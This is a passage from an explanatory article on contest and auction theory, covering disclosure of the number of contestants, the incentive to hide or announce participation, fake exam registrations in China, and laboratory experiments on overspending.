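The number of contestants can also be random because they have other contests to choose from. A programmer choosing among a dozen online competitions may not know how many others have picked the same one. In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a model in which each contestant knows their own skill but not their rivals', picks one contest and then decides how hard to try. The same effort is less of a burden for more skilled contestants, and each contest awards its prizes in order of effort.

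They found that disclosing the number of contestants in each contest doesn't change which contests people choose or the average effort of a contestant with a given skill level. This is the same averaging step as in the derivation above, with linear costs.

Deng and colleagues also say that organisers are equally well off under both policies, even if they care about the highest effort. That doesn't follow, as a small case of their model shows. Two contestants choose between two contests, each with a single prize worth 100. Their skill v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and effort e costs e/v. Each picks either contest with probability one half. Under concealment, each makes an effort of 25v². Under disclosure, each makes an effort of 50v² if the other has picked the same contest and none otherwise. Total effort in each contest averages 8.33 under both policies, but the highest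 effort averages 7.29 under concealment and 6.25 under disclosure. A contestant is more likely to be the best when there are fewer rivals, so a contestant's average effort over all contests is not the average effort of winners.

The paper's main result is that an organiser who wants to maximise total effort or the highest effort should offer a single prize, whatever competing organisers do. One who wants to attract as many contestants as possible above some skill level should split the prize money equally among the top few. The proof covers contests where contestants don't know how many rivals they face. For total effort, it extends to contests where they are told the number, but for the highest effort that extension relies on the mistaken equivalence.

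### When some bidders are likelier to turn up

Chen, Jiang and Knyazev note that their result fails if bidders have different chances of taking part. With a common prize and linear costs, disclosure then produces more total effort than concealment. Lewenberg and colleagues give an example with four bidders whose chances of taking part are one third, one half, three quarters and one. For a prize worth 100, their average bids under concealment, when they take part, are 51.8, 39.4, 27.7 and 20.7. Those who rarely take part bid the most because they expect to face rivals who usually do, while the bidder who always takes part can often win with a low bid. Total effort averages 78.5. If the bidders knew how many were competing, it would average 91.7, and the average winning bid would rise from 49.0 to 57.1.

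Concealment can be better if the bidders also value the prize differently. Let two bidders value it at V₁ and V₂, with V₁ the larger, and take part with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Solving for equilibrium as before shows that total effort under concealment, divided by total effort under disclosure, equals the smaller of

q₁/q₂ and (q₂/q₁) · (V₁/V₂)².

Concealment is therefore better when the bidder who values the prize more is also more likely to take part, but not too much more likely. In the earlier lottery example, where the contestants valued the prize at 100 and 50 and took part 80% and 40% of the time, concealment raised total effort by 12.5%. In an all-pay auction between the same two contestants, it doubles total effort, from 12 to 24. If we swap their probabilities of taking part, concealment halves total effort in the all-pay auction.

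### When bidders pay to enter

If bidders choose whether to enter, those who value the prize more tend to enter more often, which can favour concealment. Chen, Galariotis and colleagues (2023), in *On disclosure of participation in innovation contests*, studied two bidders with privately known entry costs. They found that concealment leads to higher total effort and a higher winning bid, while disclosure allocates the prize more efficiently and leaves the contestants better off.

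An example shows how both can be true. One bidder values the prize at 100 and the other at 50. Each has an entry cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, and enters if the expected profit from bidding covers it. Solving for entry and bids together gives:

| | Disclose | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the stronger bidder enters | 47% | 42% |
| Chance that the weaker bidder enters | 13% | 17% |
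| Average total effort | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Average winning bid | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Chance that the weaker bidder wins if both enter | 25% | 60% |
| Average profit of both together, after entry costs | 23.6 | 20.1 |

Under concealment, the stronger bidder knows that the weaker one enters only one time in six, so a high bid would usually waste money. The stronger bidder bids 6.7 on average and sometimes bids nothing. The weaker bidder has more reason to expect a rival, bids 8.3 on average and wins more than half the time when both enter. This encourages the weaker bidder to enter and discourages the stronger one.

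When bidders are told how many rivals they face, a stronger bidder who has a rival bids accordingly, so the prize is more likely to go to the person who values it more. The contestants gain as a group, but in this example the weaker one would prefer that the number be concealed.

The result depends on the two bidders being different. If they valued the prize equally, drew their entry costs from the same distribution and had linear bidding costs, they would enter equally often and exert the same total effort under both policies. Concealment would still give the higher winning bid, for the reason in the first example.

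### How many rivals, or how strong?

Contestants who see a list of entrants' names learn how many rivals they have and may also be able to tell how strong those rivals are. Knowing rivals' strength has different effects from knowing their number.

Boosey and colleagues show that in an all-pay auction between individuals with linear costs, revealing both who has entered and what the prize is worth to them always lowers total effort. This happens even when the number of bidders is certain. If two bidders always compete, and each is equally likely to value the prize at any amount between 0 and 100, total effort averages 33.3 when their values are private and 27.8 when each knows the other's. A bidder who knows that the rival places a higher value on the prize often gives up, and the rival can then win with a lower bid.

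If there are many bidders, an organiser who wants one excellent entry may still gain from revealing how much each bidder values the prize. Only the two who value it most will then bid, and two closely matched bidders produce a higher winning bid than many bidders do. With this range of values, as the number of bidders grows, the winning bid approaches 66.7 if they know one another's values and 50 if they don't.

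Strength can also be correlated across bidders, for example because they all depend on the same technology. *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2019) studies bidders who each value the prize at a high or a low amount. Revealing these values benefits the bidders. It lowers total effort if the correlation is weak or there are only two bidders, but tends to raise it if the correlation is strong and there are many. If the low value is zero, however, a bidder with that value is effectively absent, so revealing values amounts to revealing the number of active bidders. In that case, disclosure affects neither total effort nor profits, even though participation is correlated.

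When bids are capped, revealing the number of risk-neutral bidders never raises total effort. But Chen and Serena (2023), in *Disclosure Policies in All-Pay Auctions with Bid Caps*, found that revealing the strength of two bidders raises it when the cap is neither very tight nor very loose.

### Teams that put forward their best entry

In some contests, each team submits only its best work. Boosey and colleagues analysed groups whose members each decide whether to join and how much effort to make. The group with the highest individual effort wins, and all of its active members benefit. Members are tempted to let their colleagues do the work, and any effort below the group's best is wasted.

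If each group's members learn how much their colleagues value the prize, but other groups don't, the sum of the groups' best efforts increases. Boosey and colleagues assume that the members then leave the work to whoever values the prize most, who no longer has to allow for a colleague doing better. Their example is defence contractors competing for a contract, because research units within one company can know about one another while the buyer keeps rival companies apart.

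Here are the averages for two groups of two people, all of whom take part and value the prize at some amount between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely:

| What members know | Sum of the groups' best efforts | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own value | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Values in their own group | 53.3 | 38.1 |
| Values in both groups | 46.7 | 33.3 |

Revealing values across groups brings back the problem from individual contests, where the weaker side often gives up. But it also attracts more people when joining is voluntary, so it can sometimes work better than revealing them only within groups. Members need to know only the highest value in each group, not how many people are competing, so these results are evidence about revealing strength rather than numbers.

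The table below summarizes the results. Unless otherwise noted, they concern revealing only the number of participants, and assume linear costs, no limit on bids, and risk-neutral bidders who are equally likely to take part.

| Organiser's aim | Type of contest | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | All-pay auction | No difference |
| Total effort | All-pay auction with convex costs | Conceal |
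| Total effort | All-pay auction with concave costs | Disclose |
| Total effort | All-pay auction with a binding limit on bids | Conceal |
| Total effort | All-pay auction with a common prize and unequal chances of taking part | Disclose |
| Highest winning bid | All-pay auction with two potential bidders | Conceal |
| Highest winning bid | All-pay auction with a common prize and a Poisson number of bidders | Conceal if the mean is below about 2.1, otherwise disclose |
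| Highest individual effort | Lottery contest with one or three contestants | Conceal |
| Highest individual effort | Lottery contest with two or four contestants | Disclose |
| Total effort or highest winning bid | All-pay auction between two bidders with private entry costs | Conceal |
| Efficient allocation or contestants' welfare | All-pay auction between two bidders with private entry costs | Disclose |
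| Total effort | All-pay auction between individuals, revealing strength as well as number | Conceal |
| Sum of the groups' best efforts | Group all-pay auction in which everyone takes part, revealing strength | Disclose within groups only |

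## Does a contestant gain by hiding or by announcing itself?

Contestants can often decide whether others know they are competing. A company can announce a research project or keep it secret, and a job applicant can tell friends about an opening or say nothing. In the plain lottery contest, a contestant gains by hiding if it faces one visible rival, and by announcing itself if it faces two or more.

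Contestants earn the same average profit whether all of them are hidden or all of them are seen, provided that costs are linear and all contestants are equally likely to take part. This result doesn't cover contests in which one contestant can hide and another can't.

### A visible incumbent and a hidden rival

Suppose everyone knows that an incumbent will compete. A rival exists with probability q, and the incumbent knows q but not whether the rival exists. They choose their efforts at the same time, x for the incumbent and y for the rival.

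The rival's expected profit is V · y/(x + y) − y, so it raises its effort until

V · x/(x + y)² = 1.

The incumbent wins for certain if there is no rival, so its effort matters only with probability q. Its expected profit is (1 − q)V + qV · x/(x + y) − x, and it raises its effort until

qV · y/(x + y)² = 1.

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so x = qy. Putting this into the rival's condition gives

incumbent's effort: x = q²V/(1 + q)²

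rival's effort: y = qV/(1 + q)².

When the rival exists, it wins with probability y/(x + y) = 1/(1 + q), which is more than one half. Subtracting its effort from its expected winnings leaves

rival's profit = V/(1 + q) − qV/(1 + q)² = V/(1 + q)².

If the incumbent knew about the rival, both would spend V/4 and the rival would make V/4. The incumbent's profit is (1 − q)V + q³V/(1 + q)² when the rival is hidden. If it could always see whether it had a rival, it would average (1 − q)V + qV/4. For a prize worth 100:

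| Chance that the rival exists (q) | Incumbent's effort | Rival's effort | Rival's profit | Incumbent's profit | Incumbent's profit if it could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 76 | 81.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| 0.75 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At q = 0.5, hiding raises the rival's profit from 25 to 44.4. The rival wins two times in three and spends less than it would if it announced itself. The incumbent is worse off whether or not the rival exists, because it wastes 11.1 if there is no rival and makes 22.2 instead of 25 if there is one.

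Average total effort is x + qy, or 2q²V/(1 + q)², compared with qV/2 if the incumbent could see whether the rival was present. At q = 0.5 that is 22.2 compared with 25. The neutrality result of Lim and Matros doesn't apply, because it requires everyone to have the same chance of taking part. This contest is a special case of the two-contestant problem that Fu and colleagues studied. Setting one probability of taking part to 1 and the prize values equal in the earlier formula for their problem gives the same ratio between the two totals, 4q/(1 + q)². Their explanation that secrecy makes an even contest lopsided also fits. They asked which policy suits the organiser, but here the organiser loses much less from secrecy than the hidden rival gains.

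Secrecy hurts the organiser more in an all-pay auction. When the rival is hidden, the incumbent bids nothing with probability 1 − q and otherwise bids some amount up to qV, while the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and qV. The rival makes (1 − q)V on average, compared with nothing if the incumbent could see it. The incumbent makes (1 − q)V on average either way, but secrecy cuts average total effort from qV to q²V, which halves it when q is 0.5.

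### If both can hide

Now let two potential contestants each be active with probability one half. Each commits in advance either to show itself whenever it is active or to stay hidden, and each knows which the other has chosen. An active contestant's average profit in the lottery contest, for a prize worth 100, is:

| | The other shows itself | The other hides |
|---|---|---|
| Shows itself | 62.5 | 55.6 |
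| Hides | 72.2 | 62.5 |

For any q between 0 and 1, a contestant does better by hiding, whether the other hides or announces itself. But if both hide, each earns exactly what it would have earned if both had announced themselves. Hiding earns a contestant more than that only if the other announces itself.

### When it pays to be seen

Hiding is no longer an advantage when there is a second visible incumbent. Two incumbents who believe they have no other rivals spend 25 each. If they know of a third contestant, they spend 22.2 each, because the extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning. The third contestant therefore does better by announcing itself, which earns it 11.1. If it hides and the incumbents think it exists with probability one half, they spend 23.8 each and it earns 9.6.

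The same holds with more than two visible incumbents. A contestant that hides avoids provoking a lone incumbent, but when it faces several incumbents, it misses the chance to discourage them.

A contestant that announces itself can also keep others out. Suppose a contestant is already active, and a company is deciding whether to pay an entry cost of 40 to compete for a prize worth 100. The contestant will see whether the company enters. If the contestant hides and the company thinks there is an even chance that it has a rival, the company expects to make 55.6 before the entry cost, so it enters, and the contestant expects to make 44.4. If the contestant announces itself first, the company expects only 25 before the entry cost and stays out, leaving the whole prize to the contestant. With an entry cost of 20, the company would enter even after an announcement, so the contestant should hide.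 With an entry cost of 60, the company would stay out even if the contestant hid.

A project may also have to come into the open to raise money or hire staff. Suppose the money and staff multiply its cost per unit of effort by c, where c is less than 1. Solving the two-person contest again gives the visible project a profit of V/(1 + c)², compared with V/(1 + q)² for a hidden one, so the project should come into the open only if c is below q. If the incumbent thinks there is an even chance that the project exists, the money and staff have to cut its costs by more than half. If the incumbent is 90% sure, a cut of slightly more than a tenth is enough.

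### What silence reveals, and what nobody can prove

Contestants who know about one another may still be unsure how strong their rivals are. Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, studied contestants who can prove private information about their costs, their ability or what the prize is worth to them. If one side is the clear favourite, both sides reveal all their private information. The weakest possible underdog reveals its weakness so that the favourite will ease off, and the strongest possible favourite reveals its strength so that the underdog will give up. Contestants of every other strength then reveal theirs too, through the same unravelling that leads an organiser to disclose the number of contestants. If only one side has private information, it reveals everything even without a clear favourite.

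This argument is harder to apply to whether a rival exists at all. An absent rival is the weakest possible underdog, and the incumbent would ease off completely if it were sure that there was no rival. But an absent rival has no stake in the contest and usually no way to prove its absence. A project can prove that it exists by showing a product, a laboratory or a payroll, but proving that no project exists would require searching everywhere one might be. An ordinary rival can therefore hide by staying silent, because the incumbent can't tell a silent rival from an absent one.

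A very strong rival may still prefer to announce itself, because the incumbent may then spend less. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs the rival a ninth of what it costs the incumbent. If the rival proves its strength, the incumbent spends only 9. If the rival stays silent, and the incumbent takes silence to mean that there is either an ordinary rival or none, the incumbent spends 100q²/(1 + q)², where q is the chance of an ordinary rival. This is more than 9 when q is above 43%, in which case strong rivals announce themselves and ordinary ones hide.

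With two visible incumbents, by contrast, every active third contestant gains by proving that it exists, so the incumbents can take silence as a sign that there is no third contestant.

Denials don't help, because a hidden rival wants the incumbent to believe that it doesn't exist and so would issue the same denial as someone who really wasn't competing. Ewerhart and Lareida found that contestants always ignore claims that nobody can verify, even if a trustworthy third party passes them on. Their disclosure result can also fail when the two sides are too similar or can commit in advance to staying silent.

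Suppose an incumbent believes that a rival exists with probability q = 0.5 and orders an inspection that would find an existing rival 80% of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a rival falls to one in six and the incumbent cuts its effort from 11.1 to 2.0. A rival that escaped detection then makes 73.5, compared with 44.4 if there had been no inspection, so an imperfect search leaves the incumbent most vulnerable to the rivals that are best at hiding. On average the inspection still hurts the rival, because it lowers the rival's expected profit beforehand from 44.4 to 34.7.

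### Secrecy in research races

A race unfolds over time, so contestants can also learn from the fact that nobody has won yet. De Angelis and Ekström (2019), in *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game*, modelled two investors interested in the same opportunity, each unsure whether the other exists. Both investors see the opportunity's value change over time. Whoever moves first takes all of it, and if they move together they split it.

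If nobody moves as the opportunity becomes more attractive, each investor has more reason to think there is no rival. Suppose an investor starts by thinking there is an even chance of a rival, and an existing rival would have moved by now with probability 60%. That chance then falls to 29%, and the investor can wait longer. But if either investor planned to move at a predictable moment, the other would move just before it. In equilibrium both therefore randomise when they move, which also helps them to hide. The investor who began with the stronger belief in a rival is more likely to move at any moment, and gains more from randomising. By waiting, these investors lose only time and risk losing the opportunity, so the model deals with how soon they move rather than how much effort they make.

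In the other race models here, each firm knows that its rival exists, and the question is whether it should reveal its progress. *Information Disclosure in Innovation Contests* (Rieck, 2010) models two firms that can each make up to two attempts at an idea. Each attempt has a fixed cost, and the best idea wins a prize. One of the paper's examples is the Netflix Prize, which had a public leaderboard. A firm that sees a good idea from its rival may stop trying, which saves money.

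Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, each attempt costs 10, and an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If first attempts are public, both firms stop when the better idea scores above 90, only the firm that is behind tries again when it scores between 55 and 90, and both try again when it scores below 55. If first attempts are secret, each firm tries again when its own idea scores below about 65. With public attempts, the firms together make an average of 3.12 attempts instead of 3.30, and each firm's average profit rises from 33.5 to 34.4. But the average quality of the best idea falls from 79.0 to 78.4, so the sponsor loses a little. Rieck found that firms would disclose their results voluntarily, whether they had to decide before or after seeing their first idea.

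Firms in this model reveal how good their ideas are without revealing how the ideas work. A firm loses more by disclosing if the disclosure helps its rival. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a firm that reveals its solution to the first stage of a project lets its rival use it, so both start on the second stage. A firm that stays silent can work on the second stage alone. The disclosing firm may also have to split the first-stage reward equally with its rival, if the rival had also solved that stage in secret.

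In other models, firms reveal progress only in some circumstances. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm has reason to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly. The cost condition makes sense if the firm wants its rival to give up, since a rival that can continue for nothing has little reason to stop. In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), where firms are unsure about each other and whether the project is feasible, a firm announces an initial success if it comes early enough and otherwise hides it. A seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2023) describes a model in which each firm can either develop a product with a slow existing technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that has found the faster one may hide it to influence which path its rival takes.

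Secrecy tends to be more useful to a firm that is behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that under some conditions even a tiny head start drives rivals out. If firms can't observe one another's research spending perfectly, competition can survive, because a follower may catch up before the leader can respond. In *Chasing Contests* (2024), the leader starts with one breakthrough and the chaser with none. When the chaser's progress is hidden, the leader can't wait for news of a breakthrough, so it has to decide when to start working by estimating how far the chaser has got. A chaser without a breakthrough works from the outset and eventually gives up.

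### Rivals who do not exist

If visible rivals discourage others, a contestant may gain by inventing some. The Star's *In China’s tight economy, a fake exam-takers scheme has touched a nerve* (2026) describes a scheme to deter applicants for Chinese civil-service jobs by inflating the number of candidates. According to Yangtse Evening Post's *公考考生为了挤掉对手，虚假报名700多次* (2026), a candidate and a tutor at an exam-training company used about 5,000 illegally obtained personal records to make more than 700 false registrations in 2024 and 2025. The scheme came to light when someone tried to register and found that their identity had already been used. The two risked prosecution, which shows that they expected the scheme to work, but this isn't evidence that it deterred anyone.

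A few false names can be enough to deter a real applicant. In the plain lottery contest with a prize worth 100 and an application cost of 5, someone facing three rivals would apply, because the profit before that cost is 6.25. With four rivals that profit falls to 4, so adding one invented applicant to three real ones keeps that person out.

False names also lead rivals who have already entered to spend less. Suppose there are two contestants and one adds eight false names to the public list. The other sees ten contestants and spends 9 instead of 25. The cheat's best reply is to spend 21, which raises its profit from 25 to 49. This works only while the other contestant believes the list.

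Zeng (2026) studies which auctions give no one a reason to invent bidders in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*. In the model, the number of real buyers is random, and buyers and the seller can create false identities for free. In an all-pay auction that reveals the number of bidders, a buyer can gain by adding a false one, because buyers who place a low value on the object bid less when they think they have more rivals.

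For example, suppose two buyers each value the object at some amount between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. A buyer with a value of 50 normally bids 12.5, wins half the time and makes 12.5 on average. If that buyer adds a false bidder who bids nothing, the other buyer bids as if there were three bidders. The cheat can then win half the time with a bid of 8.3, and makes 16.7 on average. A buyer with a value above about 89 does worse by cheating, because rivals with high values bid more when they expect a third bidder.

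Concealing the number of bidders removes this advantage, since nobody sees the false bidder. In a first-price auction, it also stops the seller from inventing bidders to push bids up. Zeng shows that a first-price auction that conceals the number can protect against cheating by both buyers and the seller, but no revenue-maximising auction that reveals it can. This gives organisers a reason to conceal the number even if they would be indifferent without false bidders.

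The Chinese authorities chose to make false identities harder to use instead. Candidates had to verify their identity before registering for the 2027 national civil-service exam, for which 3.45 million people passed the eligibility check. An expert quoted by Yangtse Evening Post said that this turns a cheap bulk operation into a costly one that investigators can trace to an individual. Verification also lets honest applicants keep using the published numbers to find less crowded posts, which they couldn't do if the authorities hid them. But identity checks work only where someone controls the list of contestants. In a research race with no such list, a false claim to be competing is as easy to make as a false denial, and rivals have to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

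## What have laboratory experiments found?

In laboratory contests, people who know how many rivals they have usually spend more than theory predicts. Those who don't know, and might be alone, overspend much less. In one experiment, disclosing the number therefore raised total spending in a plain lottery contest, where theory predicts no effect. Other experiments haven't found this.

### When chance decides who takes part

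In an experiment published in 2017, Boosey and colleagues tested Lim and Matros's predictions. Participants were randomly selected to be active, as in the binomial model, and didn't know how many others were active. They compared a small pool of potential contestants with a large one, and a low participation probability (q) with a high one.

Theory predicts that a larger pool raises each contestant's effort when q is low enough. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) reports that the 2017 experiment found this increase at the low q but no significant increase at the high q. Average effort was also close to the predictions, except when the pool was large and q was high, when participants spent far more than predicted.

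Sheremeta (2013) surveyed experiments in which contestants knew how many rivals they had, and overspending was the usual result. Surprisingly, Boosey and colleagues found no overspending when participants had an appreciable chance of having no rivals.

A common explanation for overspending is joy of winning, meaning that people value winning for its own sake and so compete as if the prize were larger. Another is that people make mistakes. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied the number of contestants in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* and used models of imperfect decision-making to explain the overspending.

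Boosey and colleagues proposed a version of joy of winning that grows with the number of contestants, which they call constant winning aspirations. Suppose that winning a contest of k people is worth an extra kWV on top of the prize V, where W measures how much people enjoy winning. If they know k, each spends

V(1 + kW)(k − 1)/k²,

which is too much by a fraction kW. With W = 0.1, people overspend by 20% when there are two contestants and by 50% when there are five.

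This fits the heavy overspending in the large pool with a high q. But it can't explain why contestants didn't overspend elsewhere, because anyone who might have a rival should still overspend by at least 2W. Explaining that requires the model's other component, probability weighting, a tendency to exaggerate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Contestants who exaggerate a small chance of being alone spend less.

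Stäbler's experiment casts some doubt on the assumption that people distort probabilities. Each participant chose an effort for every possible known number of contestants, and one effort for when the number was concealed. The effort chosen for the concealed number was close to the average of the others, weighted by the true odds, as it should be if people don't distort probabilities.

### When people choose whether to enter

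In their 2020 experiment, Boosey and colleagues let people decide whether to compete. They put 216 students at Florida State University into fixed groups of six for 41 rounds. In each round, every student received 120 points and chose between a sure payment and a lottery contest for a prize of 120 points. The sure payment was 6 points in half the groups and 48 in the others. At each payment level, half the groups learned the number of entrants before choosing their effort. The rest never learned it, even after the round.

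The table gives averages for rounds 26 to 40, after entry had settled down. Total spending is a whole group's spending, calculated from the entry rate and the average spending of entrants.

| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Entry rate (predicted) | Spending per entrant (predicted) | Total spending (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disclosed | 57% (77%) | 35.4 (19.9) | 122 (92) |
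| 6 | Concealed | 48% (77%) | 44.6 (19.9) | 128 (92) |
| 48 | Disclosed | 37% (23%) | 45.7 (20.5) | 102 (29) |
| 48 | Concealed | 36% (23%) | 28.9 (20.5) | 62 (29) |

With the high payment, disclosure raised total spending by about 65%, mostly because each entrant spent more, as entry hardly changed. Entrants who learned that they were alone spent nothing in 34 of 35 cases, but those who learned that they had rivals spent more than enough to make up for it.

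With the low payment, disclosure raised entry from 48% to 57% but had no significant effect on spending per entrant or in total. This isn't strong evidence of no effect on spending, because each condition had only nine groups. The estimate for spending per entrant is consistent with anything from a 2-point decrease under concealment to a 21-point increase.

Boosey and colleagues expected disclosure to matter only with the high payment, where uncertainty about facing any rivals should restrain spending. In theory, an entrant has a 27% chance of being alone when the payment is 48, but almost no chance when it is 6. In practice, more people entered with the high payment than predicted, which cut the chance of being alone to about 11% under concealment. Spending was still much lower under concealment than under disclosure.

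Entering was a poor choice when the payment for staying out was high, at 48 points. Groups had 2.2 entrants on average, so entrants could win no more than about 53 points each per round. When the number of entrants was disclosed, they spent 45.7 points each, which left them with at most 8. When it was concealed, they were left with at most 27.

An organiser who collected the sure payment as an entry fee would have done best by charging the high fee and disclosing the number of competitors. Fees and effort would then have totalled about 210 points per round, compared with 166 if the number were concealed. With the low fee, they would have totalled about 145 under either policy.

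### Joy of winning and regret at having entered

In theory, the payment for staying out shouldn't affect what entrants spend once they know how many there are, because they have already given it up. In the experiment, entrants spent much more with the high payment than with the low one when there were few of them. With the low payment, they overspent by about 50% regardless of how many entered. With the high payment, they overspent by 125% against one rival, 75% against two and about 50% against four.

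Boosey and colleagues explain this by combining joy of winning with regret. Someone who gives up 48 points, enters and loses feels the loss of those points as well as the loss of the effort. If x is effort, P the chance of winning and z the payment for staying out, an entrant maximises

(1 + kW)VP − x − R(1 − P)(x + z),

where R is the strength of regret. Solving for equilibrium gives

effort of each = ((k − 1)/k²) · (V(1 + kW) + Rz)/(1 + R(k − 1)²/k²).

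Regret gives contestants a reason to spend more, because it makes losing worse, but also a reason to spend less, because it makes money spent on a loss more painful. Against one rival, spending more can do a lot to prevent regret. With several rivals, a contestant will probably lose anyway, so the reason to spend less becomes more important.

The best fit has W = 0.96 and R = 4.92. Here is how it compares with what entrants spent when they knew the number:

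| Number of entrants | Standard theory | Payment of 6: observed | Payment of 6: model | Payment of 48: observed | Payment of 48: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 46 | 43 | 68 | 66 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 39 | 35 | 47 | 49 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The model captures the main pattern only by combining joy of winning with regret. Joy of winning alone would produce the same overspending at both payments. Regret alone would make spending fall faster with the high payment but wouldn't explain the overspending.

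Because the model was fitted to so few averages, Boosey and colleagues tested it on new data from another 54 students, who were offered 16 points for staying out. As the model predicted, both how much students overspent and how much this fell as more of them entered were between the values for payments of 6 and 48. They found no significant evidence that W or R had changed, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large change. The fit was worse when they instead used the data from payments of 6 and 16 to predict behaviour at 48.

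The fitted W is also hard to believe as a measure of what students felt, because it implies that the joy of beating a single rival is worth 231 points, nearly twice the prize. The regret term rests on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains. The researchers measured each student's loss aversion with small gambles before the contests, and it didn't predict how much they spent. The formula describes the students' behaviour well, but the evidence that regret caused it is indirect.

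Random error explains part of the results better. If people sometimes choose at random, entry rates should move towards 50%, and they did in all four conditions. But the error model that Boosey and colleagues fitted predicts that, with the high payment, each entrant spends about 51 points whether or not the number of entrants is disclosed. Entrants spent 46 points when the number was disclosed and 29 when it was concealed.

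Risk aversion doesn't explain the results either. If everyone were equally risk-averse, entry and spending would both be lower than the standard theory predicts. More risk-averse students did enter less often in two of the conditions (low payment with concealment and high payment with disclosure). Among those who entered, risk aversion had no significant effect on spending.

### Does the disclosure effect replicate?

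Jiao, Ke and Liu (2022), in *When to disclose the number of contestants*, tested whether the better disclosure policy depends on the shape of effort costs. Liu (2021), in *Three Experimental Studies on the Design of Contests and Auctions*, describes the experiment in detail. At Wuhan University, 288 students played 25 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. Entry cost 40 points and the prize was 100 points. An effort of x cost x^(2/3), x or x^(4/3) points, depending on the condition.

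| Cost of effort | Predicted effect of disclosure on total effort | Total effort if disclosed | Total effort if concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^(2/3) (concave) | +23% | 336 | 284 |
| x (linear) | None | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| x^(4/3) (convex) | −5% | 16.1 | 18.6 |

With concave costs, disclosure raised total effort by 18%, a significant increase close to the prediction. In theory, disclosure doesn't affect entry, and all the extra effort comes from each entrant trying harder. In the experiment, though, 69% of students entered under disclosure and 62% under concealment. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it accounts for more than half of the extra effort. Effort per entrant was only about 6% higher.

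With convex costs, concealment produced more effort, as predicted, but the difference wasn't significant. The experiment had little chance of detecting the predicted difference of about 0.7 units of effort, because the standard error of the estimate was 2.

The linear case is the closest thing to a replication of the 2020 experiment, and disclosure made no difference in it. Liu compares it to the low-payment condition, where Boosey and colleagues also found no difference, but it looks more like the high-payment condition. Entering cost 40% of the prize in both cases, and the predicted chance of being the only entrant was 25% in Wuhan and 27% in Florida.

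The results probably differ partly because spending was capped in Wuhan. Entrants there had only 40 points left after paying to enter, so they couldn't spend more than 40% of the prize. In Florida, entrants who knew they had exactly one rival spent 56% of the prize on average, and this high spending made disclosure so effective there. Wuhan entrants who knew they had rivals overspent by less than 10% with linear costs. The students in Wuhan also saw everyone's entry and effort choices after each round under both policies, whereas participants in Florida never learned the number of entrants under concealment. An experiment with the Florida payments and the Wuhan feedback could show whether the difference in feedback mattered.

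Stäbler tested disclosure in an online experiment with 196 participants, recruited through the University of Mannheim, who could also sabotage each other. They were in pools of three or five, and each had a 0.25 or 0.75 probability of participating in a contest for a prize worth €18. Each person made choices with and without disclosure. Disclosure had no robust effect on average effort, and participants didn't overspend on effort, unlike those in the Florida experiment.

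The policies did differ in their effect on total performance. In Stäbler's contest, a contestant's performance is their effort divided by one plus the sabotage they receive. Under concealment, a lone contestant still makes an effort, and there is no rival to sabotage them. Concealment raised total performance by about 30% in the three conditions where an active contestant had at least a 6% chance of being alone, but made no difference in the fourth, where that chance was 0.4%.

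The gain was smaller than theory predicted, partly because contestants who knew they were alone still made some effort. Their performance increased a donation to charity, which gave them a reason to try without a rival. The donation makes the experiment useful for studying work that has value beyond the prize, but it also makes the results harder to compare with contests where effort only helps someone win.

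Stäbler's results for a larger pool of potential contestants also differ from those of the 2017 experiment. Going from three potential contestants to five reduced effort at the high participation probability, as predicted, but didn't produce the predicted increase at the low one. The 2017 experiment had instead confirmed the prediction for the low probability.

### The opposite result in auctions

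In a first-price auction, concealing the number of bidders seems to raise revenue. In *Auctions with endogenous participation and an uncertain number of bidders* (Aycinena and Rentschler, 2017), participants learned what an object was worth to them and then decided whether to pay to enter. Some then bid in first-price auctions and others in clock auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. Theory predicted the same revenue from both formats, whether or not bidders knew how many had entered.

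First-price auctions raised more revenue than clock auctions whether or not bidders were told how many were competing. Revenue was highest in first-price auctions with the number concealed, but in clock auctions disclosing it raised more. According to the paper's abstract, informing bidders also raises revenue in first-price auctions, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that concealment is best in that format. Boosey and colleagues describe the result as favouring concealment in first-price auctions, and attribute both differences to how people bid rather than how many entered.

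Different motives could explain the contrast with the 2020 contest experiment. In a first-price auction, bidders who dislike risk bid more as a precaution when the number of rivals is concealed, as in New Mexico's lease sales. The same precaution costs more in a contest, where losers pay too. Disclosure raised spending in the contest because people spent so much once they knew they had only one or two rivals.

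All-pay auctions should behave more like contests if what matters is that losers also pay. Aycinena and Rentschler (2016) also studied these auctions. Their slides, *Endogenous entry in contests with incomplete information*, describe an experiment in which participants privately know what the prize is worth to them and must give up a payment to enter. They note that bidders in all-pay auctions tend either to spend almost nothing or to bid very aggressively, and often lose money on average. According to Stäbler, their later paper found no significant difference in average effort between disclosing and concealing the number of competitors.

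### What student experiments can and can't show

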